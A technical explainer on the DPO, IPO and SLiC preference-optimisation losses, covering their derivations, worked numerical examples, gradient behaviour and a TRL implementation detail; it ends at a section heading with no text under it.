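# DPO, IPO and SLiC: how margin-based preference losses train a language model and what they leave unspecified

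## Preference pairs, log-probabilities and the training DPO replaced

Direct preference optimisation (DPO), identity preference optimisation (IPO) and sequence likelihood calibration (SLiC) are methods for fine-tuning a language model on comparisons. Each training example consists of a prompt and two responses, one of which is marked as preferred. Each method adjusts the model's parameters to make the preferred response more probable relative to the other. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) proposed DPO in *Direct Preference Optimization* as a simpler substitute for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the procedure used to train ChatGPT. IPO and SLiC are closely related to DPO, and all three train on a difference between two log-probabilities. This section therefore starts with how a model assigns a probability to text.

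### The log-probability of a response

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. The version of GPT-2 that Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, trained has 50,257 of them. For any stretch of text so far, the network computes a vector, and a final linear layer turns that vector into one score per token in the vocabulary. These scores are the logits. They can take any value, positive or negative, and the softmax function converts them into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the total:

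π_i = exp(z_i) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

If a vocabulary has three tokens with logits 2, 1 and 0, their exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which sum to 11.11. Dividing each exponential by this sum gives probabilities of 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090, so each token's probability depends on every token's logit. Adding the same constant to all the logits leaves the probabilities unchanged because the constant cancels in the division.

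The model produces a response one token at a time, each conditional on the prompt and on the tokens already written. The probability of a whole response y to a prompt x is therefore a product:

π(y | x) = π(y₁ | x) · π(y₂ | x, y₁) · π(y₃ | x, y₁, y₂) · …

Suppose a response has three tokens, to which the model gives probabilities of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1, each given the tokens before it. The probability of the response is their product, 0.01. Such products shrink quickly as responses get longer, so people usually work with logarithms, which turn the product into a sum. The log-probability of this response is −0.693 − 1.609 − 2.303 = −4.605.

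Each token contributes a negative number or zero, so long responses have large negative log-probabilities. A response of 200 tokens, each with probability 0.5, has a log-probability of about −139, which corresponds to a probability of roughly 10⁻⁶⁰. Such a response can still be ordinary, since the model had an even chance of producing each token. The raw value mostly reflects length, and researchers watch how it changes during training. If the log-probability falls from −139 to −149, the average probability per token drops only from 0.5 to about 0.475, but the response becomes some 22,000 times less likely.

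### Pairs, and the policies around them

A preference pair consists of a prompt x, a chosen response y_w and a rejected response y_l, where w and l stand for winner and loser. A person may choose between the responses, or a language model may act as judge, as Wolfe notes in *Direct Preference Optimization (DPO)*. Researchers ask for comparisons instead of scores because people find scoring hard. In early experiments, Ziegler and colleagues could not get consistent absolute scores from people, and comparisons were almost as useful as scores on synthetic tasks.

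Preference labels are noisy. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), which introduced OpenAI's InstructGPT models, reports that the labellers who produced its training data agreed with one another 72.6% of the time. When Ziegler and his co-authors themselves picked the best of four texts, they agreed in about 60% of cases, where guessing would give 25%. A pair also doesn't show how good either response is. Both may be excellent, or the chosen one may be the less bad of two failures.

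Developers normally do supervised fine-tuning (SFT) before using any comparisons. They collect prompts with good responses and train the model to raise the log-probability of those responses, token by token. Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes this as the pretraining loss applied to text in a question-and-answer format, with the prompt tokens left out of the calculation. InstructGPT used about 13,000 prompts for this stage; Tülu 3, an openly documented recipe from 2024, used about a million examples. When the SFT loss falls, the target responses have become more likely on average.

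In reinforcement learning, a model seen as a probability distribution over responses is called a policy. Preference training usually starts from the SFT model, and developers also keep a frozen copy of that model, the reference policy π_ref, to measure how far training has moved the model. When the SFT model that generated a public set of pairs is not available, Rafailov and colleagues train a stand-in to maximise the likelihood of the chosen responses, so that the reference policy is at least closer to the unknown source of the data.

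The source of the responses also matters. *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (Winata, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) follows the reinforcement learning convention, which calls data on-policy if the policy being optimised generated them and off-policy otherwise. By that definition, any fixed dataset becomes off-policy after the first update. Lambert points out that work on preference tuning uses the term more loosely, and most papers count samples from the checkpoint where preference training starts as on-policy. Responses from other models, from people or from other earlier versions of the model are off-policy. The model may be very unlikely to write such a response itself, in which case the response's log-probability is very low before training begins.

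Ziegler and colleagues tested how much fresh data matters in the training method that DPO replaced. They trained some models on comparisons collected throughout training and others only on comparisons of the original model's output. On a summarisation task, labellers preferred the model trained with fresh comparisons 71% of the time. On tasks of writing in a given style, the two approaches did about equally well.

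### Reward model first, reinforcement learning second

Researchers had used the older, two-stage method in simulated environments before Ziegler and colleagues applied it to pretrained language models in 2019. InstructGPT made it the standard approach in 2022.

In the first stage, developers fit a reward model: a language model whose last layer they have swapped for one that outputs a single number, r(x, y), for a prompt and a response. The link between these numbers and the comparisons is the Bradley-Terry model, a general formula for paired contests. It gives each item a positive strength p and sets the probability that item i beats item j at p_i / (p_i + p_j). Writing each strength as the exponential of a reward turns this into

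P(y_w preferred to y_l) = σ( r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l) ), with σ(u) = 1 / (1 + e^(−u)).

A reward gap of zero means even odds, a gap of one means a 73% chance that the labeller prefers the first response, and a gap of two means 88%. Training minimises −log σ of the gap over all the pairs. The loss for a pair is 0.69 when the gap is zero and 0.13 when it is two, and it keeps shrinking as the gap grows but never reaches zero. To get more comparisons from the time labellers spent reading, the InstructGPT team had them rank four to nine responses per prompt, and a ranking of nine yields 36 pairs.

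Only the gap between the two rewards enters the formula, so rewards of 3 and 1 fit a comparison exactly as well as rewards of 103 and 101. The data therefore don't determine the absolute level of the rewards, and the InstructGPT team set it by shifting all rewards so that the labellers' demonstrations scored zero on average. Rafailov and colleagues call this freedom a well-known under-specification of such preference models and show that it does no harm in the two-stage method. Two reward functions whose difference depends only on the prompt imply the same preferences and lead to the same optimal policy in the second stage.

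In the second stage the language model writes responses to a set of prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm, usually proximal policy optimisation (PPO), makes high-scoring responses more likely. The objective has a brake built in:

maximise E[ r(x, y) ] − β · KL( π(· | x) ‖ π_ref(· | x) ), with y drawn from π.

The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the policy has moved from the reference policy. To estimate it, one samples a response from the current policy, adds up its token log-probabilities under each policy and takes the difference, log π(y | x) − log π_ref(y | x). In effect, training subtracts β times this difference from the response's reward. If a response has become 148 times more likely than it was under the reference policy (a log-ratio of 5), the subtraction is 0.5 at β = 0.1 and 5 at β = 1. Raising β therefore keeps the policy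 closer to the reference policy and leaves the optimiser less freedom to increase reward.

Without the KL penalty, the best policy would put all its probability on whichever response the reward model scores highest. Rafailov and colleagues want to avoid this because the reward model is accurate only for text resembling its training data, and because a useful model should keep some variety in its answers. Ziegler and colleagues wanted to keep the text coherent. They expected a policy trained only to raise a sentiment score to write incoherent text, and as they let the policy drift further, its scores rose while its samples became less natural. *Aligning language models with human preferences* (2024) justifies the penalty theoretically by showing that the whole objective corresponds to a form of Bayesian inference and that the penalty keeps the distribution from collapsing. The penalty is also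 computed on responses the policy has just produced, so if probability moves to some unforeseen kind of text, that text appears in the samples and counts toward the penalty.

Labellers preferred the output of the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT, trained this way, to that of GPT-3 at the same size 85% of the time. But the training was complicated and took a lot of memory and computation. By Wolfe's count, PPO keeps four models in memory at once: the policy, the reference policy, the reward model and a value function that estimates future reward. The policy must also generate new text throughout training.

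Rafailov and colleagues derived the DPO loss from the same KL-regularised objective. A developer can minimise this loss directly on a fixed set of preference pairs, with no separate reward model and no sampling during training. They tested it in 2023 on models of up to 6 billion parameters. DPO has not fully replaced reinforcement learning across the field. In the September 2026 edition of his book, Lambert judges that methods based on reinforcement learning "continue to win out", and published recipes often combine them with DPO.

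### One gradient step, and two log-probabilities

DPO and its relatives train by gradient descent, as SFT does. They compute the loss on some examples, find the change in parameters that would lower it fastest, and take a small step in that direction. *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) sets out the simplest case, SFT on a single token, where the gradient with respect to the logits is the model's distribution minus the target distribution. In the three-token example, with the second token as the target, the gradient is (0.665, −0.755, 0.090). A step of size one against it moves the logits from 2, 1 and 0 to 1.335, 1.755 and −0.090, and the probabilities to 0.362, 0.551 and 0.087. The target's probability rises and the other two fall, because probabilities must sum to one. In a real network the logits cannot move separately, since they all come from the same parameters, and a step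 taken for one response also shifts the probabilities of many others, including responses to other prompts. Ren (2025), in *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning*, splits this side effect into three factors: the gap between prediction and target, which drives the change; the similarity between the two examples as the network processes them, which determines how much of the change carries over; and the normalisation that the softmax imposes. The decomposition is an approximation for small steps. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) applies it to models that refuse too many requests, but only to the first token of a response, because whole sequences are harder to handle.

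The two responses in a preference pair answer the same prompt and often share much of their wording, so their log-probabilities tend to move together, even though a training step pushes one up and the other down. The losses of DPO, IPO and SLiC depend on the two log-probabilities through their difference, chosen minus rejected, which is called the margin. These losses do not specify what either log-probability should be. *A Common Pitfall of Margin-based Language Model Alignment* (Yuan, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) calls losses of this kind margin-based.

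Suppose the chosen response starts at a log-probability of −140 and the rejected one at −145, a margin of 5, and training widens the margin to 15. The pair may now stand at −135 and −150, with the chosen response more likely and the rejected one less likely. It could also stand at −125 and −140, with the rejected response more likely than before, or at −150 and −165, with the chosen response about 22,000 times less likely than before. The loss is the same in all three cases because it constrains only the difference between the two log-probabilities, not what happens to each. Adding the same amount to two rewards has no consequence, but a log-probability determines how often the model writes the response. The last outcome is a problem in practice, and *Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) still treats the loss of probability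 by preferred responses as a defect of DPO that needs a remedy.

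## How DPO, IPO and SLiC define their losses

DPO and IPO both begin with RLHF's KL-regularised objective. Their inventors solved that objective on paper and turned the solution into a loss on preference pairs. SLiC has a separate origin in work on summarisation, and its loss on a pair contains no reference policy. It depends on the model's margin,

m = log π(y_w | x) − log π(y_l | x).

DPO and IPO subtract the reference policy's margin on the same pair, which gives the reference-adjusted margin:

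h = [ log π(y_w | x) − log π(y_l | x) ] − [ log π_ref(y_w | x) − log π_ref(y_l | x) ].

When training starts from the reference policy, the two brackets are equal, so h is zero for every pair. The model's margin m starts at its value after supervised fine-tuning.

### DPO: the reward rewritten through the policy

Rafailov and colleagues start from the RLHF objective for a given prompt. Writing out the KL divergence brings everything under one expectation:

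maximise E[ r(x, y) − β log( π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ) ], with y drawn from π.

The reward can move inside the logarithm, where it multiplies π_ref(y | x) by exp(r(x, y)/β). These products do not sum to one over all responses, so one divides them by their sum, Z(x) = Σ_y π_ref(y | x) exp(r(x, y)/β), to get a proper distribution π*. The objective then equals

β log Z(x) − β KL( π ‖ π* ).

The first part does not depend on π. A KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions coincide, so the best policy is π* itself:

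π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp( r(x, y)/β ) / Z(x).

Suppose a prompt has only three possible responses, with reference probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and rewards of 1, 2 and 0. At β = 1 the optimal probabilities are 0.36, 0.59 and 0.05. At β = 0.5 they are 0.18, 0.81 and 0.01.

For a real model this formula is hard to use directly. Z(x) is a sum over every possible response, and with GPT-2's vocabulary there are about 10⁹⁴⁰ responses of 200 tokens. Rafailov and colleagues therefore turned the formula around and solved it for the reward:

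r(x, y) = β log( π*(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ) + β log Z(x).

The unknown term β log Z(x) depends on the prompt alone, so it is the same for both responses in a pair. The Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference between their rewards, and in that difference the term cancels:

r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l) = β log( π*(y_w | x) / π_ref(y_w | x) ) − β log( π*(y_l | x) / π_ref(y_l | x) ).

In the three-response example with β = 1, the log-ratio is log(0.587/0.3) = 0.671 for the response with reward 2 and log(0.360/0.5) = −0.329 for the response with reward 1. The two log-ratios differ by exactly 1, as the rewards do.

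The last step is to put the model in training, π, in the place of the optimal policy and fit it to the comparisons by maximum likelihood, as one would fit a reward model. The right-hand side is then β times the reference-adjusted margin, and the loss on a pair is

L_DPO = −log σ( β h ).

This is the reward-model loss of RLHF with βh in place of the reward gap. Rafailov and colleagues call β log(π(y | x)/π_ref(y | x)) the implicit reward of a response, since the policy now also serves as the reward model. They also prove that the loss can still represent any preferences that Bradley-Terry can express. Among reward functions that differ only by an amount depending on the prompt, one has Z(x) equal to one, and it has exactly the form of an implicit reward. The same derivation works for rankings of several responses with the Plackett-Luce model, which generalizes Bradley-Terry.

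The derivation guarantees that DPO and RLHF share an optimum if Bradley-Terry fits the preferences perfectly and training finds the global minimum. The KL penalty is part of the derivation but is not a term in the loss. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) describes the constraint as implicit in the use of the reference policy. Computing the loss requires four log-probabilities per pair, two from the model and two from the reference policy. The reference policy is frozen, so its two values need computing only once. Hugging Face's open-source training library TRL offers this as an option to save memory and sets β to 0.1 by default, according to its DPO manual, *DPO Trainer*.

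### IPO: a bounded function of the preference probability

Azar and colleagues (2023), in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, questioned the use of the Bradley-Terry model in this derivation. Because the model gives each response a single score, it cannot represent a cycle in which people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. Azar and colleagues were more concerned with what happens when preferences are nearly certain.

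To study it, they wrote a general objective directly in terms of preference probabilities. Let p*(y ≻ y′) be the probability that a randomly chosen person prefers y to y′, and let μ be the distribution that produced the responses in the dataset. The objective, for a given prompt, is

maximise E[ Ψ( p*(y ≻ y′) ) ] − τ · KL( π ‖ π_ref ), with y drawn from π and y′ from μ.

Here Ψ can be any non-decreasing function, and τ is the strength of the KL penalty (β in DPO). If Ψ(q) is the log-odds, log(q/(1 − q)), and Bradley-Terry holds, the objective has the same optimum as RLHF and DPO. This is because the log-odds that y beats y′ then equal r(y) − r(y′), and averaging over y′ leaves the reward r(y) that RLHF maximises, minus a constant.

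Log-odds grow without limit as a probability approaches one. Raising a preference probability from 50% to 75% adds 1.1 to the log-odds, and so does raising it from 99% to 99.66%. The objective therefore rewards a gain of 0.66 percentage points on a nearly unanimous comparison as much as a gain of 25 points on an evenly split one. If everyone prefers y to y′, the log-odds are infinite, and so is the reward gap that Bradley-Terry requires. The optimal policy then gives y′ zero probability for any value of τ, so the KL penalty has no effect on that comparison.

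Few preferences are unanimous, but a small sample can make them look that way. Azar and colleagues give an example in which 80% of people would prefer response y to the alternative. If a dataset contains three independent labels for the pair, there is about a 51% chance (0.8³) that all three favour y. With one label per pair, the observed preference is always 0% or 100%. They argue that RLHF is less affected because developers regularise the reward model, so it underfits such data and its rewards stay finite. DPO has no separate reward model, so it lacks this protection.

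Their remedy is to take the identity function, Ψ(q) = q, which cannot exceed one. They call the method identity preference optimisation. The reward of a response becomes its average probability of beating a response drawn from μ, written p*(y ≻ μ), and the optimal policy follows from the same algebra as before:

π*(y) = π_ref(y) · exp( p*(y ≻ μ)/τ ) / Z.

Since this reward lies between zero and one, the optimal policy can change the relative probability of two responses by a factor of at most exp(1/τ). The optimal policy also depends on which alternatives were sampled for comparison, because the same response has a higher reward against weak alternatives than against strong ones. *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (2026) uses the explicit formula to separate the effect of the sampling distribution from that of the reference policy. In the log-odds version, under Bradley-Terry, the optimum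 does not depend on the alternatives because they contribute only a constant to the reward.

To obtain a loss, Azar and colleagues take the ratio of the optimal probabilities of two responses, which cancels Z. For the optimal policy, the reference-adjusted margin between any y and y′ must satisfy

h(y, y′) = ( p*(y ≻ μ) − p*(y′ ≻ μ) ) / τ.

IPO then minimises the expected squared difference between the two sides over pairs drawn from μ. This loss is zero at the optimal policy. The IPO paper proves that this is the only minimum, provided that μ and π_ref give positive probability to the same responses and the search covers policies that do so too. The proof writes the policy through one logit per response, which makes the loss quadratic in the logits. The only direction in which the loss stays constant is adding the same amount to every logit, which doesn't change the policy.

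A dataset contains only individual labels, not the average preferences p*(y ≻ μ). "A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences" shows that one can replace the whole right-hand side with I/τ, where I is 1 if the labeller preferred y and 0 otherwise. This changes the value for any one pair, but it changes the expected loss over all pairs only by a constant. The proof relies on h being a difference between a quantity for y and the same quantity for y′.

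The usual form of the loss comes from counting every labelled pair in both orders. With the chosen response first, I is 1 and the loss is (h − 1/τ)². With the rejected response first, I is 0, h changes sign, and the loss is h². The average of the two is

½(h − 1/τ)² + ½h² = ( h − 1/(2τ) )² + 1/(4τ²).

The final term is a constant, which leaves

L_IPO = ( h − 1/(2τ) )².

At τ = 0.1 the target for h is 5, so the loss on a pair is lowest when training has multiplied the ratio of the chosen response's probability to the rejected one's by e⁵, about 148. Winata and colleagues write the loss as (τh − ½)², which is the same loss multiplied by τ².

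IPO's target is relative to the reference policy, so a model can have zero IPO loss on a pair and still give the rejected response a higher probability. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) shows that this happens when the reference policy's margin is below −1/(2τ). If the reference margin is −8 and the target is 5, the model's margin ends at −3.

IPO gives every pair the same target for h, but when labellers disagree, the average loss is lowest at a smaller h. If a prompt has only two responses and 80% of labellers prefer the first, that value is (0.8 − 0.2)/(2τ), which is 3 when τ = 0.1. The average DPO loss is lowest where βh equals the log-odds of 80%, so h is 13.9 when β = 0.1. At 99% agreement, the values are 4.9 for IPO and 46 for DPO. At full agreement, they are 5 and infinity.

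### SLiC: a hinge on the model's own margin

Sequence likelihood calibration predates DPO and at first did not use human preferences. *Calibrating Sequence Likelihood Improves Conditional Language Generation* (Zhao, Khalman et al., 2022) introduced it for tasks such as summarisation and question answering. Datasets for these tasks usually contain one target text per input. A model trained on them learns to give plausible texts a high probability, but its probabilities often rank candidate texts poorly by quality. Researchers had already found that searching through more candidates for a high-probability text could make the output worse.

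The method adds a stage after supervised fine-tuning. The fine-tuned model generates several candidates for each training input, and a similarity function scores each candidate against the target text, using the model's own internal representations of the two. For a pair of candidates, the one closer to the target takes the role of y_w. The loss has two parts:

L_SLiC = max( 0, δ − m ) + λ · L_reg.

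The first part is a hinge loss, which decreases linearly as the margin m rises and is zero once m reaches δ. In the 2022 paper, δ is written as β, but it is a target for the margin and is unrelated to the β of the KL penalty.

The second part, the regulariser, keeps the model near its fine-tuned state. Zhao and colleagues tried two versions. One is the ordinary SFT cross-entropy loss, and the other is a KL divergence from the fine-tuned model, computed at each token. Both are applied to the supervised target text and not to the candidates in the pair, unless a candidate happens to be identical to the target.

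In tests on four summarisation datasets with a model of about 500 million parameters, SLiC without a regulariser improved ROUGE, a score for word overlap with the target, by 3.48% over the fine-tuned model. The gain was 4.06% with cross-entropy as the regulariser and 4.09% with the KL term, so most of it came from ranking the candidates. The hinge loss improved the score by 4.27%, compared with 3.47% to 3.63% for three other ranking losses.

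Zhao, Joshi and colleagues (2023), in *SLiC-HF*, replaced similarity to a target with human preferences. Their loss for a pair is

L_SLiC-HF = max( 0, δ − m ) − λ log π(y_ref | x),

where y_ref is a target text, not the output of a reference policy. It can be the supervised target for the prompt, or the candidate that a trained ranking model judges best. The authors describe the extra term as playing a role similar to RLHF's KL penalty without requiring a second copy of the model in memory. It directly raises the log-probability of y_ref, and only when y_ref is the chosen response does it act on that response directly.

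SLiC-HF built its preference pairs in two ways, both using human comparisons of Reddit summaries. The first used the labelled pairs directly, although other models had written the summaries. In the second, the SFT model wrote eight summaries per post, and a ranking model trained on the human comparisons arranged them into pairs. The model being trained had 770 million parameters and the ranking model had 11 billion. The margin δ was set to 1.

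An automatic judge rated the SFT model's summaries above the human-written references 45% of the time. The rate was 83% after training directly on the labelled pairs and 86% after training on the model's own ranked summaries. Using the best-ranked candidate as y_ref instead of the supervised target made almost no difference (85.5% against 86.2%). The judge was the same model that had ranked the summaries for training, which favours the second method, but people also preferred that method's summaries to those of a 6-billion-parameter model trained with PPO, 66% to 34%. Part of that lead may come from length, since its summaries were longer and the two models did about equally well after controlling for length.

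The direct version's hinge loss fell as expected, but its summaries kept getting longer without leveling off. The paper tentatively attributes this to the off-policy pairs and uses an earlier checkpoint for the comparison.

### One family of convex functions

*Generalized Preference Optimization* (Tang, Guo and colleagues, 2024) gives the three losses a common form by treating learning from pairs as a classification problem, in which the task is to predict which of two responses the labeller preferred. A classifier that predicts from a score gap is right when the gap has the correct sign. Counting errors gives a loss that gradient descent cannot use, because it is flat everywhere except for a jump at zero. Statisticians usually replace the count with a convex function f (one whose graph never bends downward) that slopes down at zero. Applying f to the scaled reference-adjusted margin βh gives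 a general preference loss, f(βh).

The logistic function log(1 + e^(−βh)) gives DPO, the squared function (βh − 1)² gives IPO, and the hinge function max(0, 1 − βh) gives a version of SLiC. Other functions from the statistics literature, such as the exponential loss e^(−βh), give new methods.

Tang and colleagues changed SLiC to fit the common framework. They replaced the model's own margin with the reference-adjusted margin and left out the supervised term. They also rescaled IPO so that its squared loss has its minimum at h = 1/β, which means their β corresponds to 2τ in the original paper. The table gives each loss as its original paper defines it, with the common framework's hinge loss on a separate line.

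| Loss | Function | Reference policy in the margin? | Target margin | Extra term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | −log σ(βh) | Yes | None; the loss falls as long as h grows | None |
| IPO | (h − 1/(2τ))² | Yes | h = 1/(2τ) | None |
| SLiC, 2022 | max(0, δ − m) | No | m of at least δ | Cross-entropy on the target text, or token-level KL to the fine-tuned model |
| SLiC-HF, 2023 | max(0, δ − m) | No | m of at least δ | Cross-entropy on y_ref |
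| Hinge in Tang and colleagues | max(0, 1 − βh) | Yes | h of at least 1/β | None |

TRL's "hinge" option resembles the last line, but Hugging Face credits it to a later method, RSO, which applies SLiC's hinge to probabilities normalised by the reference policy. Choosing this option alone therefore does not reproduce SLiC-HF. Users can add a supervised loss on the chosen response, but the margin is still measured relative to the reference policy.

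The frame also helps to compare values of β. Near h = 0, any smooth f is approximately a straight-line term plus a squared term. The straight-line term rewards a larger margin, and the squared term penalises distance from zero. For small h, every smooth loss in the family therefore behaves like IPO, with a penalty whose strength depends on the ratio of f's curvature to its slope. This ratio is half as large for the logistic function as for the squared function, so DPO needs twice the β to penalise distance from zero as strongly as IPO does. The approximation does not work for the hinge, which has no curvature at zero.

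In February 2024, Tang and colleagues reported summarisation experiments in which the loss functions reached similar peak quality at similar distances from the starting model. The functions needed different values of β to do so, and choosing β well appeared to matter more than choosing the function.

### What each method regularises

RLHF computes its KL penalty on the policy's own samples, whereas DPO and IPO compute their losses only on the responses in the dataset. In Tang and colleagues' approximation, the squared term penalizes h², averaged over the dataset's pairs. They show that the gradient of the true KL divergence matches that of a similar squared penalty computed on fresh samples from the current policy. If the policy moves towards text that the dataset does not contain, the dataset penalty may not increase.

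In the paper's experiments on a summarisation dataset, the two measures rose and fell together during training when β was large, which kept the model near its starting point. With a small β, the relationship was much looser. In a toy example built from mixtures of Gaussians, the dataset penalty had local minima away from the reference policy, so gradient descent could reduce the penalty without reaching that policy. The paper therefore cautions against arguments that rely on the global minimum, as DPO's does.

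IPO's target keeps h finite, but h depends on the two responses' probabilities only through their ratio. *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) points out that IPO, like DPO, limits how far this ratio moves from the reference policy's ratio but not how far each probability moves. SLiC and SLiC-HF do constrain the log-probability of the supervised target, but their hinge doesn't limit how far the probabilities of the two responses in the pair can rise or fall together.

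### One pair in all three losses

Suppose the reference policy gives the chosen response a log-probability of −40 and the rejected one −42. After some training, the model gives them −45 and −52. The reference policy's margin is 2, the model's margin m is 7, and h is 5. The table shows each loss before and after this training. Before training, the model was identical to the reference policy. The SLiC lines show only the hinge term, first with the δ from the 2023 experiments and then with a larger one.

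| Loss | Setting | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | β = 0.1 | 0.693 | 0.474 |
| IPO | τ = 0.1, target 5 | 25 | 0 |
| SLiC hinge | δ = 1 | 0 | 0 |
| SLiC hinge | δ = 10 | 8 | 3 |

For DPO, βh is 0.5, so the loss is −log σ(0.5) ≈ 0.474, and a higher margin would lower it further. For IPO, h is exactly at its target. For SLiC with δ = 1, the hinge was already zero before training because the SFT model's margin of 2 exceeds δ, so this pair would not have changed the model.

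The chosen response has become less likely, but none of these values shows it. Its log-probability fell by 5, which makes it about 148 times less probable than under the reference policy. The rejected response's log-probability fell by 10, so the margin grew. In DPO, the implicit rewards are −0.5 and −1.0, and the loss depends only on their difference, 0.5. If y_ref were the chosen response, SLiC-HF's extra term would reflect the drop, rising from 4.0 to 4.5 with λ = 0.1.

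### Related losses, and a detail in the software

Several later methods change the quantities that enter the loss. SimPO, for example, keeps a margin but drops the reference policy. According to PyTorch's documentation, it uses a response's average log-probability per token as the reward and adds a target for the gap between the rewards of the preferred and rejected responses. Averaging keeps a response from scoring lower merely because it is long.

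Kahneman-Tversky optimisation (KTO) uses individual responses labelled desirable or undesirable instead of pairs. Its loss pushes the implicit reward of desirable responses above a common baseline and that of undesirable responses below it. Self-play preference optimisation (SPPO) scores the two responses in a pair separately. Hugging Face describes it as pushing the chosen response's reward towards ½ and the rejected response's towards −½. In the worked example, the chosen response's reward of −0.5 is higher than the rejected response's −1.0, but neither is at its target.

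Length also matters for anyone who uses IPO through TRL. In Hugging Face's *TRL documentation* for version 0.9.4, the IPO loss averages log-probabilities over the response's tokens, whereas DPO sums them. The documentation attributes the averaging to the IPO paper, but the paper's derivation uses the probability of the whole response without dividing by length. The current documentation (latest stable release 1.10.0) identifies TRL's beta with the paper's τ and no longer mentions averaging. It does not state whether Hugging Face removed it, so users have to check the code of their installed version.

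If both responses in the worked example have 20 tokens, averaging over tokens reduces h from 5 to 0.25. With τ = 0.1 the target is still 5, so the loss is 22.6 instead of zero, and the summed margin would have to reach 100 to meet the target. If the chosen response has 10 tokens and the rejected one 20, both averages have fallen by 0.5 since training began, and the averaged h is zero. A value of τ tuned for one version is therefore of little use in the other, and results reported for "IPO" are hard to compare without knowing which version was used.

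## How each loss moves the margin during training

The margin h starts at zero for every pair, and gradient descent changes it in small steps. The derivative of the loss determines how large those steps are and when they stop.

### One direction, different strengths

Write the loss on a pair as f(h). By the chain rule, its gradient with respect to the model's parameters θ is a number times a vector:

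∇_θ f(h) = f′(h) · [ ∇_θ log π(y_w | x) − ∇_θ log π(y_l | x) ].

The vector in brackets is the chosen response's gradient minus the rejected response's gradient. The reference policy is frozen and contributes no gradient, so the vector is the same whether the loss uses h or, like SLiC, the model's own margin m. On a single pair, DPO, IPO and SLiC without its regulariser therefore all move the parameters along the same line. They differ only in the number −f′(h), here called the push, which widens the margin when it is positive and narrows it when it is negative.

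In the common form of the three losses, the push is βσ(−βh) for DPO's logistic function and 2β(1 − βh) for IPO's squared function. For the hinge, it is β when h is below 1/β and zero above that. The table gives the values at β = 0.1.

| h | Logistic (DPO) | Squared (IPO) | Hinge (SLiC) |
|---|---|---|---|
| −20 | 0.088 | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| −10 | 0.073 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 0 | 0.05 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| 10 | 0.027 | 0 | 0.1 just below, 0 just above |
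| 20 | 0.012 | −0.2 | 0 |
| 50 | 0.0007 | −0.8 | 0 |

At h = 0 the squared loss pushes four times as hard as the logistic loss, but multiplying every push by four hardly changes the steps taken by optimisers such as Adam and RMSProp, which divide each gradient by a running estimate of its size. The way the push varies with h matters more, because a training step averages the gradients of a whole batch. In a batch of two pairs, one at h = −10 and one at h = 20, the logistic loss pushes the first pair six times as hard as the second. The hinge loss pushes only the first pair, and the squared loss pushes the first pair's margin up and the second's down. Each pair has its own gradient vector, so the three losses move the parameters in different directions.

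SLiC's original hinge depends on m and has its threshold at δ. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey, writes SLiC-HF's push as an on/off switch, next to a constant weight λ on the supervised term. Once a pair's margin passes δ, only the supervised term still trains on that example. Pairs already past δ at the start get no push, so *Unintentional Unalignment* (2024) has to make an exception for them in its general analysis of margin-based losses. Such a pair stays inactive unless updates from other pairs bring its margin back below δ. A later version of SLiC subtracts the reference policy's margin, and *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024) describes it as a hinge variation of DPO. In this version no pair is inactive at the start, because h is zero for every pair.

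### Where the margin stops

As a simplified example, suppose the gradient vector keeps a constant length and a push of 0.1 widens the margin by 0.1 per step. With β = 0.1, the hinge loss raises a pair's margin h from 0 to 10 in 100 steps and then stops pushing. The squared loss brings it to 9 after about 115 steps and 9.9 after about 230, and the margin keeps getting closer to 10. The logistic loss needs about 270 steps to reach 10, 840 to reach 20 and 2,200 to reach 30. Its margin never stops growing, but each further increase of 10 roughly triples the total number of steps.

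DPO therefore has no finite optimum on a finite dataset with consistent labels, provided the model can widen the margins of all the pairs at once. Optimisers that rescale small gradients weaken the slowdown calculated above. In practice, the final margin depends on the learning rate and number of steps the developer chooses. Developers usually guide these choices by the loss on held-out pairs, which starts to rise when the model overfits. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) reports five-epoch DPO runs (five passes through the data) with GPT-2 and the 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model. Most had their lowest validation loss at the end of the first epoch.

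IPO's loss widens a pair's margin when it is below a finite target and narrows it when it is above. A margin can overshoot the target because training on similar pairs also widens it. SLiC's hinge loss does not narrow a margin that overshoots.

Azar and colleagues illustrated the difference between DPO and IPO in 2023 with a bandit problem with three possible responses. The policy had one logit per response, and the reference policy was uniform. When the labels ranked the responses consistently, DPO converged to always giving the top response, however strong the regularisation. IPO did so only when regularisation was weak, and stayed close to the reference policy when it was strong.

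In a dataset with one label per pair, where A beats B, B beats C and A beats C, the policy cannot meet IPO's target margin of 1/(2τ) on all three pairs, because the margin between A and C is the sum of the other two. The loss is lowest when the margins between A and B and between B and C are each two thirds of the target. At τ = 1 the target is 0.5, and the probabilities of A, B and C are 0.45, 0.32 and 0.23. At τ = 0.1 the target is 5, and the probabilities are 0.96, 0.03 and 0.001. Under DPO, the probability of A approaches 1 in both cases.

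The bandit experiment confirms the algebra, but it is weak evidence about language models. Its responses share no wording with one another, and Azar and colleagues trained the policy until it converged, whereas developers usually stop DPO long before that.

### Does IPO overfit less in language models?

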